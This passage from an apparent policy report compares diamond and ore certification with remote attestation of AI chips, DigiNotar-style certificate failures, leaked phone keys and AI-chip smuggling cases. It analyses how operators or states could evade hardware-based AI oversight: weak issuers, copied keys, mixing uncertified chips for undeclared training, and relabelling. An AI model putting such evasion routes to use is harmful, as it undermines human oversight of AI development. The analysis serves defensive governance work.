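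The Airlock is such a case. Anyone may host one, because the family and the travel agency "check what runs, not who runs it". They do this by remote attestation, in which the host's hardware uses its secret key to prove what software it is running. Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's open software and the descriptions of the tools, but the parties must also trust the maker of the attesting chip.

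The specification that a proof relies on may be wrong. For example, a travel contract could require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, and the agent could then prove that a useless trip complied. But both parties can read the specification and ask for changes before they sign, while they have no comparable way to inspect a finished chip.

### From the specification to the data centre

A user who relies on a proof-checking device also relies on everyone who helped make and deliver it. The table shows this chain of trust for one device.

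| Step | What happens | Who can check it later |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Experts write down in a formal language what the device may run | Anyone who can read the language |
| Design | Engineers design the circuits and prove that they meet the specification | Anyone with the design files and a proof checker |
| Fabrication | A factory makes the chip | Inspectors who watched production or take samples apart |
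| Key insertion | The factory puts a secret key in the chip, or has the chip generate one, and records the matching public key | Hardly anyone who was not there |
| Signature | The issuer signs a certificate that links the public key to the approved design | Anyone can check the signature, but not the facts behind it |
| Shipment | Carriers take the device to the buyer | The recipient, from seals and tracking records |
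| Installation | Technicians connect the device in a data centre | An inspector on site |
| Remote attestation | The device signs a report on the software it is running | Anyone who can contact it |

The specification, the design and the attestation are data that people anywhere can copy and examine. The steps from fabrication to installation happen in particular places, and outsiders mostly learn about them from the people who were there. The diamond and ore schemes had the same problem at the mine, where they relied entirely on what one buyer or tagging agent wrote down.

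Key insertion has no equivalent in the mineral schemes. The chip signs messages with a secret key, which is a long number. The public key lets anyone check those signatures but not produce them. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a suitable chip keeps the secret key where nobody can extract it, and its signed reports tie the running software to that particular hardware. This works only if the secret key exists nowhere else, because someone with a copy could sign reports in the device's name from any computer.

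Designers of such hardware have not always considered the physical steps part of their task. The 2024 memo stated in a footnote that it did not cover securing the assembly chain, which includes inspecting factories and tracing components in transit. A year later, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the supply chain would have to satisfy every party that relied on the devices.

### One attestation exchange

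A regulator might use remote attestation to ask whether a chip in a foreign data centre is an approved proof-checking device with the current rules installed. A typical exchange would go as follows:

1. The regulator's computer chooses a long random number and sends it to the device.
2. The device calculates a short code from the software it has loaded. Any change to the software would change this code.
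3. The device puts the random number and the code into a report, signs the report with its secret key, and returns it with its certificate.
4. The regulator's computer confirms that the report contains the number it has just sent.
5. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the report.
6. It uses the issuer's public key, which it already has, to check the signature on the certificate, and makes sure that the certificate has not expired.
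7. It looks for the certificate's serial number on the issuer's revocation list, which names the certificates that the issuer has cancelled.
8. It compares the code in the report with the code of the approved software.

The random number prevents the data centre from replaying an old answer. Without it, the operator could record a report while the approved software was running, install something else and send the recording whenever the regulator asked. The number has to be long, because if it had only eight decimal digits, an operator with a million recorded answers would have a 1 per cent chance of holding the right one. With 128 binary digits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so a million recordings would almost certainly not include the right answer.

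All of this uses familiar technology. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites an architecture for remote attestation published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. It also cites a 2025 standard format for the signed statements.

If all the checks succeed, the regulator knows that someone with the secret key has just signed this report, and that the issuer certified that key and has not cancelled the certificate. To conclude that an approved device is running the approved software, the regulator must also assume that only an approved device holds the key and that its circuits measure the software correctly. Both assumptions depend on the factory and the issuer. Import confirmation in the Kimberley Process is similarly limited because it exposes only forged certificates.

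### How a device differs from a diamond

A device certificate has advantages over a KP certificate. A secret key connects it to one device, whereas only a seal connects a KP certificate to its stones. If someone replaces the device, the substitute can't sign with the right key, and the next attestation fails.

Regulators can also keep checking a device after its sale. The KP no longer covers a diamond once a cutter has polished it, but a regulator could query a chip every day while it is in use. Investigators who doubt a diamond certificate years later must first find the stones. If a regulator doubts a device certificate, it can add the certificate to the revocation list, and everyone who checks the list will then reject the device.

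The design can let such a refusal disable chips as well as damage reputations. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. If the authority withheld the next update, a device would keep running for up to three months, or six weeks on average. Daily tokens like those Tegmark and Omohundro describe would cut this to a day at most, but a fault at the issuer could then stop every honest user's chips just as quickly. ITSCI had no comparable power over the ore that the M23 looted, which kept its value for anyone willing to buy it without tags.

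These powers work only on devices with the right circuits. A counterfeit without the blocking circuit would keep running when the updates stopped, and its owner would lose only customers who ask for attestation. That loss may be small, because the owner of an AI chip can train a model on it in private, without selling the chip or showing its certificate to anyone. Exclusion from the market does more harm to a diamond smuggler, who earns nothing until a buyer accepts the stone.

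### Who would issue the certificates

The manufacturer is the obvious issuer, because it already controls fabrication and key insertion and knows more than anyone else about what left the factory. NVIDIA, for example, vouches for the keys in its own chips. But a manufacturer profits from every device it certifies, and a foreign government may suspect it of doing favours for its home government. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge for checks that rely on the AI chip itself.

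A national authority, as in the KP, or an international body could sign instead. Petrie and colleagues envisage a body that would keep a register of all powerful AI chips. They also suggest that changes to the devices' rules could require signatures from several major states, so that no government could rewrite the rules alone. Joint signatures work well for rules because every signatory can read the text. They are less informative on a device certificate unless each signatory has its own evidence of what the factory made. An authority that signs because the manufacturer has filled in the form correctly adds no new information. Officials in Cameroon did much the same when they accepted a trader's purchase receipt as proof of origin.

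### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries rather than devices or companies. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would assess whether a state has adopted minimum standards for civilian AI and can enforce them. In one version, the state would license AI companies, any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ operations. Small states could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them. The proposal draws partly on civil aviation, where the United States can bar the airlines of a country whose regulator falls short of international standards.

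The proposal doesn't include device certificates, though it recommends exploring a register of AI hardware with a unique number for each item. The proposal is still relevant to such certificates because someone has to decide which national authorities' signatures to accept. If the IAIO certified a country, others would have a reason to trust the devices that the country's authority had approved.

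Trade restrictions would enforce the certification. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. The KP also bars trade with outsiders, but only in rough diamonds. The IAIO's import ban would extend to finished products, which makes it broader and much harder to enforce. A customs officer can see that a parcel contains diamonds but can't tell from a machine part which AI helped to design it, or where. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The limit on chip exports looks more practical, and it would deprive an uncertified country of the means to build advanced AI, in addition to the customers lost through the import ban.

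Admission to the IAIO's club would be stricter than admission to the Kimberley Process was in 2003. The IAIO would examine a country's laws and also whether its regulators get results, as the FATF does for rules against money laundering. A check of this kind might have kept the Republic of Congo out of the Kimberley Process.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that the IAIO should certify a country only after it has written the trade restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then be automatic, and states would have to organise to avoid it. This removes one excuse for inaction, but the KP's ban on trade with outsiders is compulsory too, and its members' difficulty has been agreeing to make a fellow member an outsider. The IAIO would face the same decision whenever it considered withdrawing a certificate. The proposal leaves the IAIO's voting rules open, with consensus among the options.

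The United States inspects other countries' aviation regulators itself, in addition to the international audits, and Trager and colleagues would let states do the same for AI. An importing country with doubts about a certified country could then investigate and act on its own findings. Some KP members thought they had less freedom than this. In 2004, for example, the Swiss authorities felt bound to admit the Republic of Congo's diamonds.

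## How a device certificate could become false

Proof-checking devices are still mostly proposals, so nobody is known to have laundered a certificate for one. But websites and phones have relied on similar certificates for years, and some of those were false. The table pairs the laundering routes known from diamonds and ore with their counterparts for devices.

| Route for diamonds or ore | Counterpart for devices | Reason to expect it |
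|---|---|---|
| An export office certifies foreign stones as local | An issuer signs for hardware that does not meet the approved design | Cases with website certificates |
| Someone moves a tag from one sack to another | A genuine device's secret key vouches for other hardware | Cases with phones |
| A dealer hides smuggled stones in a certified parcel | Certified and uncertified chips work together, and only the certified ones report | Analogy |
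| A trader sells goods off the books or under a false description | A factory makes unrecorded chips, or a dealer relabels them | Counterfeits of ordinary electronics, otherwise analogy |
| A swindler prints a false certificate | A forger signs a false certificate without the issuer's key | None; this route should nearly disappear |

A forged paper certificate can fool an officer, but any computer would reject a device certificate without the issuer's digital signature, so the forger's best remaining option is to get the real issuer to sign a false one.

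### Weak issuers

A weak issuer might be a licensed factory that leaves the checking circuit out of some of its chips, or a national authority that signs whatever the factory sends it. The certificate would still be genuine, and the chip would pass every step of the attestation exchange. The Republic of Congo's diamonds reached Switzerland with correct papers in the same way.

The danger grows with the number of issuers. Suppose each independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of certifying a false device. With five issuers, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5 per cent. With 60, the number of participants in the Kimberley Process (KP), it is about 45 per cent.

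When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate confirming that the site controls the bank's web address. Companies and public bodies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser accepts certificates from a long list of authorities. In general, any authority on the list can certify any website. A bank that chooses a careful authority is therefore still exposed to false certificates from careless ones, just as Sierra Leone's good diamond certificates did not stop stones from leaving through Liberia.

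According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for one of the network company's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal tests. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, but it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, when three were still valid. Microsoft accepted Fina's certificates by default, but Apple, Google and Mozilla, which had shorter lists of trusted authorities, did not, so their users were safer. Cloudflare's conclusion that a single rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk therefore overstates the danger in this case.

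### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government's online services. In 2011 an intruder broke into its network and used its equipment to sign false certificates. According to *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder entered the company's web servers on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July.

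DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, during a routine check. By the end of the month it had revoked 332 certificates, going by the counts in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), and believed it had contained the breach. Fox-IT later listed 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more.

One of the certificates DigiNotar had missed was for Google's websites. In August someone used it to impersonate Google and probably intercepted users' e-mail and passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because people can share an address or use several. The attack continued for more than three weeks, until DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August.

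DigiNotar could not have revoked the certificate earlier from its own files because, as Prins found, they contained no record of it. Browsers could ask a DigiNotar server whether a certificate was still valid, but the server normally answered "good" unless the certificate was on its revocation list, so it approved certificates that DigiNotar did not know existed. On 1 September the company changed the server to reject every serial number it did not recognise.

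The intruder had also tampered with the records on the issuing servers, so a lack of suspicious entries could not rule out false certificates. Some of the false certificates might even have matched legitimate ones in every respect that a browser checks. The rules therefore required revoking every certificate the affected authorities had issued, including those of honest customers. Officials face a similar choice when a dealer has mixed rebels' diamonds into a large parcel and nobody can pick them out.

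Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, according to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*. This also disrupted the Dutch government's online services, as the title of IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* indicates. The Dutch telecommunications regulator ended the company's registration on 14 September (OPTA, *Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener*, 2011). A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the Google certificate became public.

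DigiNotar kept its issuing servers in a highly secured room, but Prins found strong indications that someone on the company's management network could reach them. One weak password gave access to all of them, the public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. A device issuer could make the same mistake by guarding its factory well but neglecting the security of the computer that signs the certificates.

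### What browsers require in 2026

Browser makers now demand much more of certificate authorities. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a full audit every year without gaps and a public report on every incident. A company that buys an authority cannot assume that Chrome will keep trusting it. Since 15 June 2026, authorities have also had to enter a preliminary version of each certificate in a public log before issuing the final one.

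Audit reports on certificate authorities are becoming more detailed. *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (Mozilla, 2026) points out that traditional reports give little information about which controls the auditor tested and how. For audit periods that start in or after July 2027, certificate authorities must obtain a report that lists the controls, the tests and any failures. An auditor's report on a chip factory would be far more useful in this form than as a statement that the factory complies.

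TLS certificates also expire sooner now. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 (DigiCert, *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*). The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate describes the facts at the time of issue and becomes less reliable as they change, and that services for checking revocation do not protect users adequately.

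Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage but do little against a quick attack. If the false Google certificate issued on 10 July 2011 had lasted 47 days, it would have expired on 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it, and most of the interception would still have happened.

Browser makers sometimes expel certificate authorities. Chrome rejects certificates that Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock issued after 31 July 2025. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites repeated compliance failures and unkept promises to improve as the reasons. In July 2026 Google found that the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional had broken one of Google's newer rules, and set a cut-off of 30 September (Firmaprofesional, 2026).

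Google could take these decisions alone, whereas KP members have to reach a consensus before they suspend a country. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets the web's common rules, needs only two-thirds of the votes from authorities and a majority of those from browser makers to pass a proposal. The shorter lifetimes passed by 25 votes to none among the authorities, with five abstentions, and by four to none among the browser makers.

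Regulators could likewise reserve the right to reject a weak issuer of device certificates, but they would find it harder to notice one. The victim of a false website certificate can recognise it, as Google could because it had never asked DigiNotar for a certificate. If a factory certifies a chip that does not check proofs, the chip's owner may welcome the false certificate, and nobody else is being impersonated.

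Renewing a certificate would confirm less about a chip than it does about a website. An authority can check again whether an applicant controls a web address, but it cannot check over a network how a factory built a chip. A renewed device certificate would therefore show little except that somebody still holds the key.

Chrome still accepts certificates that an expelled authority issued before a cut-off date, because they will soon expire. A chip may run for years, so the same rule would keep an expelled issuer's falsely certified chips in use. If regulators instead rejected all of that issuer's older chips, honest owners would lose expensive equipment.

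### Leaked keys in phones

A device's secret key can end up outside the device, which is the equivalent of moving a tag from one sack to another. This has happened with Android phones, which use such keys to prove to banks and other services that their hardware and software are in an approved state.

Manufacturers had to install a key from Google in every phone that ran Android 8.0 or later (Google, 2019). Some manufacturers failed to protect these keys, and some keys leaked, according to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*. Other devices could then use the leaked keys to produce reports that looked authentic to any service that did not check for revoked keys.

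When Google revoked a leaked key, honest owners' phones from the same batch also failed the check. Phones in a batch shared a key so that a service could not use it to identify a particular phone. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says that Google normally revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. Revocation may take longer if many devices would be affected, and Google usually delays it if the phones can securely receive new keys.

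Google's lasting remedy was to stop installing secret keys at the factory. Under the new system, the factory handles only public keys, and phones later receive short-lived certificates over the internet. This lets Google revoke one phone without affecting the rest. Phones that launch with Android 16 can use only this system. Since 10 April 2026, phones on the new system have relied only on a new master certificate, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*. Older phones with factory keys cannot switch to it.

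A-SIT Plus, whose software checks such reports, thinks leaked keys usually do little harm, because criminals who want to defraud bank customers have cheaper methods and heavy use of a leaked key soon gets it revoked. The main exceptions are services that use the phone's report to decide whether to admit a device. A regulator of AI chips would be in much the same position, so this reasoning applies less to device certificates.

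The makers of AI chips can avoid one of the phones' problems by giving every chip its own key, because a data centre does not need to hide which chip is answering. Regulators can then reject one chip's key without affecting other chips. But the phone leaks are good evidence that some manufacturers will mishandle keys, even when the system's designer has told them to keep the keys safe.

### Certified and uncertified chips in one data centre

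Certified chips can still be identified after an operator mixes them with others, unlike diamonds in a mixed parcel. But the operator can use the certified chips to hide what the others are doing. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 certified chips and 800 uncertified ones. The certified chips block forbidden programs and send accurate reports. The uncertified chips, which might be old models or smuggled ones, run whatever the operator wants. Every certificate is true, but a regulator who relies on the reports alone will not learn what the uncertified chips are running.

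Baker and colleagues separate two questions that inspectors of an AI agreement would have to answer: whether an operator's declared work is what the operator claims, and whether there is any undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. A certified chip's reports are good evidence on the first question, but they cannot show what a neighbouring chip is doing if that chip never reports.

Their answer is to add checks from outside the chips. Monitoring devices on the network could compare the data passing between chips with the work the operator has declared. Sensors could measure the data centre's use of electricity, from which inspectors would estimate how much computing took place. This amounts to a mass balance:

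undeclared computing = computing estimated from power use − computing declared

Suppose each chip in the example, including its cooling, uses one kilowatt when fully busy. The declared chips then account for 1,000 kilowatts. If the meter shows 1,800, about 800 chips' worth of computing is missing from the reports.

This test has a margin of error, as do geologists' estimates of diamond output. A 10 per cent error could hide about 180 chips at this data centre, which is tolerable because Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same percentage error could hide 10,000. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could probably get round both the chips' own security and the external monitors until research has advanced considerably. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but their value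 depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a 2024 memo, suggests encrypting an AI model so that it runs only on other devices of the same kind. This would stop an operator from training a model on certified chips and then moving it to uncertified ones, but it would do nothing about a model trained entirely on uncertified chips. A finished model may contain no trace of the chips that trained it, much as a polished diamond has lost the surface features that hinted at its source.

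No treaty yet depends on chips that report their own work, so there are no cases to study. The analogy with mixed parcels is still strong, because the operator can put certified and uncertified chips in the same building without breaking any certificate.

### Unrecorded production and relabelled chips

A factory could make more chips than it records. Without certificates, the extra chips could not pass attestation, but they could do the undeclared work in a mixed data centre. If a dishonest issuer certified the extra chips, they would resemble the surplus ore at Nzibira, where agents had more tags than the approved mines could use.

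Inspectors could count the silicon wafers that enter the factory, but some of the chips on every wafer are faulty. Suppose 1,000 wafers hold 60 chips each, and inspectors know only that between 65 and 75 per cent of the chips usually work. The factory could then have produced anything from 39,000 to 45,000 good chips. If it made 45,000 and declared 39,000, inspectors could not detect the other 6,000 by comparing the declaration with the wafer count. To rule this out, they would have to see the factory's test results or watch it destroy the faulty chips.

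An undeclared factory is a worse problem, because there are no records to compare. Secret production of the most advanced chips seems much less likely than secret diamond digging, because the chips require very large plants and equipment that few companies can supply. This is a judgement about the industry rather than a conclusion from cases.

Relabelling is a well-known fraud in ordinary electronics, where dealers sell used or inferior chips under new markings. Relabelled parts can reach even buyers with strict requirements and strong reasons to check. In 2012, for example, the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported suspected counterfeit parts in the supply chains of several military aircraft.

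A relabelled chip would fail remote attestation, because a new marking does not give it a secret key. The fraud would work only where someone relied on the marking, for example if an issuer certified a chip without testing it. A dealer might also do the reverse and sell a powerful chip relabelled as a weak model that needs no certificate. The buyer would then have no reason to request an attestation report from the chip.

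### Where the comparison with minerals breaks down

Copying is the most worrying difference. A tag can close only one sack at a time and smugglers need a truck for every load of coltan, but someone with a copied key can use it on any number of machines at almost no extra cost. But if each key belongs to a single chip, heavy copying leaves evidence. A regulator would have reason to investigate if the same key were used in two data centres, or to report more work than one chip could do. Google finds some leaked phone keys by analysing the reports that phones send. A launderer who used each copied key only once would be much harder to notice, but would need a new key for every false chip.

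Regulators can recheck a device after its sale and revoke its certificate. But DigiNotar's missing records show that an issuer can revoke only the certificates it knows about, unless the check rejects all unknown ones. *T-Edge* (2024), which describes a security design for computers outside data centres, notes that a compromised root secret may be impossible to replace if the manufacturer fixed it permanently in the chip. Others can refuse to deal with that chip, but an honest owner cannot make it trusted again. If the secret is in battery-powered memory, the scheme's operator can erase it and install a new one.

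Advanced chips come from a few factories, whereas Guinea's diamonds came from around 100,000 diggers, so inspectors could realistically be present at every stage of chip production. Tegmark and Omohundro want to secure AI chips, their factories and their supply chains early, directly after nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. But having so few manufacturers also makes a failure more damaging. If one manufacturer certified most of the world's AI chips and lost control of its signing key, regulators would have to either accept certificates they could not trust or reject them and disrupt most honest users. Google already considers the number of affected phones when it decides how quickly to revoke a key.

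A state may also want the false certificate for itself. Governments that certified smuggled minerals stood to gain taxes and business, but a government that broke an AI agreement might gain a far more valuable military advantage. States may already have sought false website certificates. SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge* reported that experts believed Iran's government was behind the DigiNotar attack and wanted to spy on dissidents. The evidence is incomplete. Fox-IT traced the intruder to Iran but did not identify a government, and the hacker claimed to be punishing the Netherlands over the Srebrenica massacre.

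A state with its own chip factory and certifying authority could order them to sign false device certificates, whereas whoever attacked DigiNotar had to break into a foreign company. This is an argument by analogy, but the mineral trade offers close precedents, including the Republic of Congo's certificates for diamonds it had not mined. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days because it was a small company in a country that cooperated with the investigation. Other governments would find it harder to reject a major power's device certificates, because they would first need evidence from factories and data centres which that power controlled.

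## How restricted AI chips have been re-exported through third countries

The smuggling of ordinary AI chips is the closest existing evidence on laundered hardware. The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China in August 2022, and a black market soon followed, according to *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (Associated Press, 2026). The smuggled chips are genuine, but their paperwork is false about who will use them and where.

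### What the seller has to know

An exporter needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China or Hong Kong. The rule also covers re-export, so a foreign company that lawfully buys a server needs a licence to sell it on to China. Shipments to some other countries need no licence, and for these the seller relies largely on an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods and where.

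The seller also has to look into the buyer. A Fudan University summary of the American guidance mentions checking the source of the customer's money and any link between its ultimate owner and an embargoed country. The customer should also have been in business before October 2022, which helps to exclude shell companies. If officials distrust a particular customer, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send the seller an "is informed" letter, which is formal notice that shipments to that customer need a licence (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

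Most of these checks fall on the first buyer, who may be several sales away from the user. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Factories outside the United States make the chips, so American officers may never have physical access to them.

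### Dummy servers for the inspectors

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. One was Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the American server maker Supermicro. The others were a manager in the company's Taiwan office and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The following account comes from the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, and all of it is allegation.

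Many of the servers came from assembly plants in the United States. They went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. The defendants and Company-1's executives produced false records that named Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

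Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Prosecutors specify no other diverted amount, though much of the rest may also have gone to China. Commentators sometimes mistake the total value of Company-1's orders for the amount smuggled, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* does.

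The defendants still had to make the missing servers appear to be in Southeast Asia. When Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, its auditors found a warehouse that the defendants had stocked with thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants later reused some of the replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

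Smugglers had used this trick before. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Like a tag on a sack of ore, a serial-number sticker can be attached to the wrong item. But a replica that does not work cannot start up, let alone pass remote attestation, so inspectors who chose a few machines themselves and switched them on would have exposed the display.

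The Justice Department did not explain what first alerted investigators. Its evidence includes the camera footage and the defendants' messages to one another on encrypted apps. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). Officers also arrested Sun, but the Taiwan manager was still a fugitive when the charges became public.

### Chips labelled as generic parts

A smaller case, Operation Gatekeeper, has produced guilty pleas. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would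 receive them. The chips went to China, Hong Kong and other destinations, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026.

The Wire China reports that prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. The complaint against Gong alleges that his associates obtained chips through straw buyers, who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that need no licence. Gong's workers then allegedly took the chips to American warehouses and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan". The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly agreed to keep the people inspecting the goods from mentioning China, and discussed what story might persuade officials to release a detained shipment.

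The new labels and papers made the restricted chips look like generic parts, for which a customs officer has no reason to request a licence. A smuggler who can misdescribe the goods does not need a company in a third country to act as the end user, although the straw buyers still had to deceive the seller.

US authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash over the whole investigation, so they recovered a good part of what this network handled. They announced no comparable seizure in the Supermicro case.

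### What sellers noticed and what they missed

Sellers' checks can work. Within two weeks of the charges against Liaw, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Hong Kong national of conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The complaint, as described by the Daily Signal, alleges that from May 2023 the three used the names of Thai companies to try to order 750 servers for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for China. By February 2024 the purchases had fallen through, and Nvidia and Supermicro had tipped off federal authorities.

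Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its checks worked well, because the buyers received no chips from it. That is fair for the Thai orders. But prosecutors say Supermicro's co-founder helped Company-1 get past the compliance team, and customer questionnaires are unlikely to stop that. Even an honest first buyer can later resell chips to someone unknown to the manufacturer.

The facts are much less clear in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. Commerce Department investigators began examining it in 2024. The Associated Press reports that Singapore is investigating alleged "false declarations" about server purchases and whether servers shipped to Malaysia went on to another destination. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips never entered the country and that the company routed them through Singapore to other places. If so, much of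 Singapore's part in the trade was on paper, and its customs officers had no chips to inspect.

American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and questioned an executive, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her. As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges or court filings against the company, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

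Nvidia says it has complied with all export controls. It points out that BIS never sent it an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed, and that it voluntarily stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Commerce investigators had asked for its sales records a month earlier, as Gioino notes, so Nvidia already had some reason for concern.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied that anyone was diverting the company's chips. On 1 December 2026 he told House committees under oath that some had reached China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees. Two days later he said the same in public to the Senate Banking Committee (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) reports his claim that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed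 had not diverted any chips.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI, a research group, has the best current estimate of how many chips have been diverted. It counts them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate, which includes undetected smuggling, is 660,000, and it is 90 per cent confident that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

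The result depends on how much smuggling remains hidden, which Feldgoise compares to the submerged part of an iceberg. If the known cases are half of the total, smugglers moved about 600,000 H100-equivalents. If they are a tenth, the total is three million, almost twice Epoch's upper limit. The known cases vary widely in size. In one case Fortune describes, prosecutors said that a scheme had sent 400 A100 chips to China and that officers had stopped attempts to smuggle ten supercomputers and 50 H200s. Even if each A100 counted as an H100, those 400 chips would be little more than a thousandth of the known total.

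Epoch puts the 300,000 H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35 per cent of China's total supply on the median estimate and 57 per cent at the upper limit.

Earlier estimates had less evidence behind them. A working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Among other methods, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS 2025). The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable, with good reason, since a dealer can advertise chips that have not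 arrived and two dealers can advertise the same ones.

Estimates of smuggled diamonds are uncertain partly because nobody knows how much the mines produce. Nvidia and the server makers know how many chips they have sold, but it is unclear how many of those chips stayed where the buyers said they would.

### Papers that certify a destination

Company-1's alleged role resembles that of a dealer who re-exports diamonds through Dubai. The goods pass through an intermediary country with papers that look genuine because real companies signed them. The exporter checks the first buyer and never meets the next one. Because the exporter earns money from each sale, it has a reason to accept a plausible story, as does a government that collects tax revenue on the diamonds it certifies.

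The papers for chips certify a destination, whereas those for diamonds certify an origin. A diamond's origin cannot change after an official signs the certificate, but an end-user statement is a promise about the future, which can fail even if the buyer is sincere. If a data centre in Malaysia buys 1,000 chips for its own use and goes bankrupt two years later, its creditors may sell them to a broker who ships them to China. No inspection at the time of export could have revealed this, so someone has to keep checking where the chips are for as long as they are worth smuggling.

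The final buyers also differ. Diamond buyers in Antwerp insist on certificates, so rebels need them, but a Chinese company that buys a smuggled server knows what it is getting and has no use for an end-user statement. The false records at Company-1 only had to satisfy Supermicro and the US government. Requiring importers to turn away goods without papers, as the Kimberley Process does, would have had no effect because China does not enforce US export controls.

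None of these cases involved a false device certificate or a stolen key, so they are only indirect evidence about how someone might launder proof-checking hardware. They are much better evidence that inspectors who rely on labels may be looking at replicas, and that an operator who wants uncertified chips for undeclared work can buy them on an established black market.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

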